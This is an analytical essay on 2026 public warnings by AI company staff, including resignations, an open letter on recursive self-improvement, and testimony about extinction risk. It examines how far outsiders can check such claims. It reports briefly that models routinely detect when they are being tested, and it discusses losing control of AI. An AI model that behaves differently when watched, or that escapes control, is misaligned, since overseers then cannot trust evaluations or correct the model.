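OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed of mishandling confidential information. Other staff spoke out in 2026 without revealing documents. They resigned publicly, signed an open letter or posted under their own names. This is usually safer than leaking and exposes fewer trade secrets, but outsiders may have little evidence to check.

The public statements that staff made in 2026 contained plenty of judgement, several demands and few new facts. Outsiders can check some kinds of claim more easily than others. Whether a manager cancelled a test is a question of fact, and company records could confirm an employee's account. An employee's estimate that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is a judgement, and equally informed colleagues may disagree with it. A demand for a pause in development also depends on values and politics.

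### Two resignations in February

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had been a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for the New York Times, she argued that users had confided in the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit this. She expected the first advertisements to follow the company's rules but feared that later ones would not. She proposed remedies, including independent oversight of how companies use such data.

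The advertising test was already public, so Hitzig's essay mostly offered judgement. It was still useful because she had relevant expertise and explained her reasoning in enough detail for readers to assess it themselves.

Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic on 9 February was much harder to interpret. He led the company's safeguards research team, although the headline of NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* suggests he led all its safety work. His letter mentioned conflicts of values, rising global crises, and the poets Rilke and William Stafford. Commentators guessed that Anthropic had compromised on safety. When a warning is this vague, readers have to guess at the facts, and the company has no specific allegation to answer.

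### A letter that executives signed

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called for tools to slow automated AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The newsletter The Attack Surface counts 1,224 signatories of what appears to be the same statement. They include Anthropic's chief executive and co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines.

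Signing together protects people because a company can't easily punish everyone. Suppose a company is willing to dismiss at most five people over a letter. If five of its staff sign, all of them could lose their jobs, but if 500 sign, the average risk is at most 1 per cent. The risk is higher for organisers, for anyone the company already wanted to dismiss, and for the first people to sign, unless the organisers keep the early names secret until enough others have joined. The right-to-warn letter in 2024 had only thirteen signatories, so they had much less of this protection.

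The drawback of a statement that more than a thousand people at competing companies will sign is that it is unlikely to accuse any of those companies of anything. The 1,300 signatures are also not 1,300 separate pieces of evidence, since many signatories will have read the same research and discussed it with one another.

*Pacing the Frontier* is also weak evidence that staff can criticise their employers. Suppose 30 per cent of employees would sign such a letter at a company that tolerates criticism. At a company that punishes it, perhaps 28 per cent would still sign if the chief executive had done so, and a few might sign to please the boss. An outsider who counted the signatures could hardly tell the two companies apart. If the letter instead accused the chief executive of breaking a safety promise, the figures might be 30 and 2 per cent, and a long list of names would be strong evidence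 of tolerance. (All these percentages are invented.)

Some company leaders express the same worries outside open letters. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An OpenAI employee who repeated this view would be agreeing with the company's own chief scientist.

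Executives' signatures let outsiders compare their words with their companies' conduct. Nolan reports that OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also says that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan. Neither company has strictly broken a promise, because the signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not commit their companies to using them.

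### What Coxon disclosed

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned, writing that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in almost every field.) His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Others had said much the same before, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn’t?*

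His main factual claim was that his colleagues developing AI sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before the decade was over, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but two serving Anthropic researchers publicly supported him. Their replies appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

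Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, added that senior employees were generally more concerned than junior ones. Hubinger's estimate extends to about 2036, so it supports Coxon's account of the fear more than it supports the date Coxon gave.

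Coxon did not allege a specific breach of Anthropic's safety rules. The day after he resigned, he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that racing would force it to cut corners. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, similarly stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate, not fake. Coxon also told Mills that it was "just a daily fact" of his work that models detected when people were testing them. Developers had already published examples of this, but he was describing how common it had become.

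His demands went further than those in *Pacing the Frontier*. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he argued preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

### What he gave up and how Anthropic replied

Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any of their equity vests, and Coxon left after about four. He told Mills that he left before any of his shares vested. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) says that he resigned before they had "fully vested", which could suggest that he kept some, but his own statement is more specific and fits the six-month rule. No published account gives the value of what he lost. If he had stayed until November, his first shares would have vested at about the time the company listed on the stock market.

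Giving up money is good evidence that a person is sincere, but not that the person is right. In November, Coxon called his OpenAI equity "blood money" but said he would keep it. After people ridiculed him, he promised to give its full value to AI safety organisations.

Anthropic did not immediately comment on the resignation. A spokesperson later said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, and said it supported a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace releases. It did not dispute any particular fact, but Coxon had made few factual claims that it could dispute.

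*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for action within days. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and others proposed a special committee. But Republican leaders showed little urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November election.

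On 5 October, Coxon told a New York City Council hearing that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control to AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. When Menin asked how likely a catastrophe was, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered, "I don't know", and said that even 1 per cent would be unacceptable, Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. One of the bills under discussion would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the resulting fines.

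| Speaker | Position | Main factual claim | What they gave up | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoë Hitzig, February | Researcher at OpenAI | None that was new | Her job; any lost equity is not public | No reported change to OpenAI's advertising plans |
| Mrinank Sharma, February | Head of safeguards research at Anthropic | None specific enough to check | His job; any lost equity is not public | Speculation about his reasons |
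| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | More than 1,300 staff, including executives | None about a particular company | Nothing reported | Anthropic supported a joint slowdown; OpenAI began training a stronger model |
| Jacob Coxon, September | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic, formerly at OpenAI | Executives privately fear what they are building | His job and his unvested Anthropic equity | Calls for action in Congress; testimony in New York |
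| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, September | Serving leaders of Anthropic safety teams | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Nothing reported | Wide press coverage |

### Leaving or objecting from within

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation goes wrong, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. The possibility of exit can make voice more effective, because managers listen to people they are afraid of losing. But the organisation loses its best critics if those who care most leave first.

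Before resigning, Coxon raised his concerns with his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, but he concluded that even safety work there "felt like being complicit in the race". Hubinger stayed and said in a public post that the company had no plan. The post is better evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism than its founders' signatures on a letter, although he softened the criticism by praising the company's efforts.

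Hirschman also saw that leaving does not protect people from a harm that affects everyone. A researcher who resigns from an AI developer is still exposed to whatever it builds, so some may decide to stay and try to prevent the worst. This reason to stay seems stronger as the company becomes more dangerous, so a worried employee can postpone resigning indefinitely.

A former employee no longer has a job to lose but also stops receiving new information. If Buck and Anders are right that inside knowledge gives a lead of about two and a half months, Coxon knew a good deal more than informed outsiders when he testified in October but had lost most of that advantage by late November. Facts that a company never publishes stay valuable for longer, but confidentiality agreements usually prevent former employees from revealing them.

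On 13 November, Coxon said a chart from Anthropic's presentation to investors showed an important reason for his resignation, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026). The chart plots Anthropic's "compute multiplier" for pretraining from July 2024 to October 2026. A multiplier of 4 means the company can train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. Steady percentage growth would appear as a straight line on the chart's logarithmic scale, and Coxon took the shape of the curve to mean progress was accelerating.

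The chart's vertical axis has no numbers, and a footnote describes the points as internal approximations for illustration only. Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought this made the chart meaningless. Thariq, who had worked at Anthropic until October, replied that the footnote was standard legal wording and that people should take the chart seriously. Coxon said he wished he could discuss the absolute figures but would not break his confidentiality agreement. So although he could tell outsiders which published fact to worry about, they did not have the numbers to judge whether he was right.

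### Are the warnings advertising?

Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger of AI to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours established companies, according to Axios. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", 404 Media reported. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders.

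The suspicion is reasonable when an executive calls a product frighteningly powerful and then proposes rules the company could easily meet. It is much less convincing when a former employee asks governments to stop companies from improving their models, since this would damage their business. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had a financial interest in the industry as long as he kept his OpenAI shares, but he was criticising OpenAI too.

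Anthropic's prospectus is also some evidence against the theory that warnings of extinction are marketing. If such warnings helped to sell shares, the company would have had a reason to emphasise them to investors, but Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. This evidence is not conclusive, because prospectuses are cautious legal documents. Even if the warnings are good publicity, they could still be true.

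### How typical are the speakers?

News coverage favours the most alarming employees, and those who resign in protest are unusual almost by definition. Coxon seems more pessimistic than some worried colleagues. He considers losing control "more likely than not", while Hubinger puts the chance of extinction at "more than 10 per cent", although the two estimates are not directly comparable.

The 1,300 signatures show that concern about the pace of development extends well beyond a few people. But Anthropic alone had 5,300 employees in September, so the signatories were probably a small minority of the industry's staff. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid or never seen the letter. The signatories supported tools for slowing development, which a person can do without believing that extinction is likely.

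Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10 per cent chance when asked specifically about losing control of AI. More recently, The Attack Surface described interviews with 25 AI researchers, and 20 of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The interviews were too few to measure opinion across the field, and the survey is four years old, but together they make it hard to dismiss the speakers as isolated eccentrics.

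An anonymous staff survey could easily test Marks's claim that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Until someone publishes one, the claim is his informed impression. He knows many of his colleagues but probably talks most to those who share his interests.

### Current facts and distant risks

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so no employee can report from experience how one would behave. Many researchers also doubt that AI will improve itself explosively. People who already expect superintelligence may be more likely to join companies trying to build it, so employees' shared belief may partly reflect who applied. One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility.

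Insiders know more about the present facts on which predictions of extinction depend, including how quickly training is becoming more efficient, how often models recognise that they are being tested, and whether the company has a safety plan for its next systems. Those facts can't establish the probability of extinction, but they can make a forecast more or less plausible.

Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence deserves more weight than his estimate of 10 per cent, because he leads the relevant work and the admission is embarrassing for his employer. Anthropic could rebut the statement by publishing a plan, but nothing it could publish today would disprove the estimate. Marks's view that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" deserves similar weight, because he knows those methods directly from his own work.

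Coxon's admission that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety deserves some weight, since it weakened his own case. But he had worked there for only four months, on pretraining, so he could easily have missed a breach elsewhere in the company. His account of executives' private fears would be stronger if he had described who said what and when, although naming colleagues could have harmed them.

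Interviews, such as those on frominside.ai in September, can be more useful than letters because an interviewer can ask whether the speaker saw something personally or heard about it from a colleague. An evaluator with access to a company's staff and records could check many claims about its current work, so Axios was too sweeping when it called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", though the description is fair for the predictions.

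Insiders' policy demands deserve less deference than their technical judgments. A pretraining researcher may know better than a legislator how fast models are improving, but has no special knowledge of whether a ban would get through Congress or whether China would comply with one.
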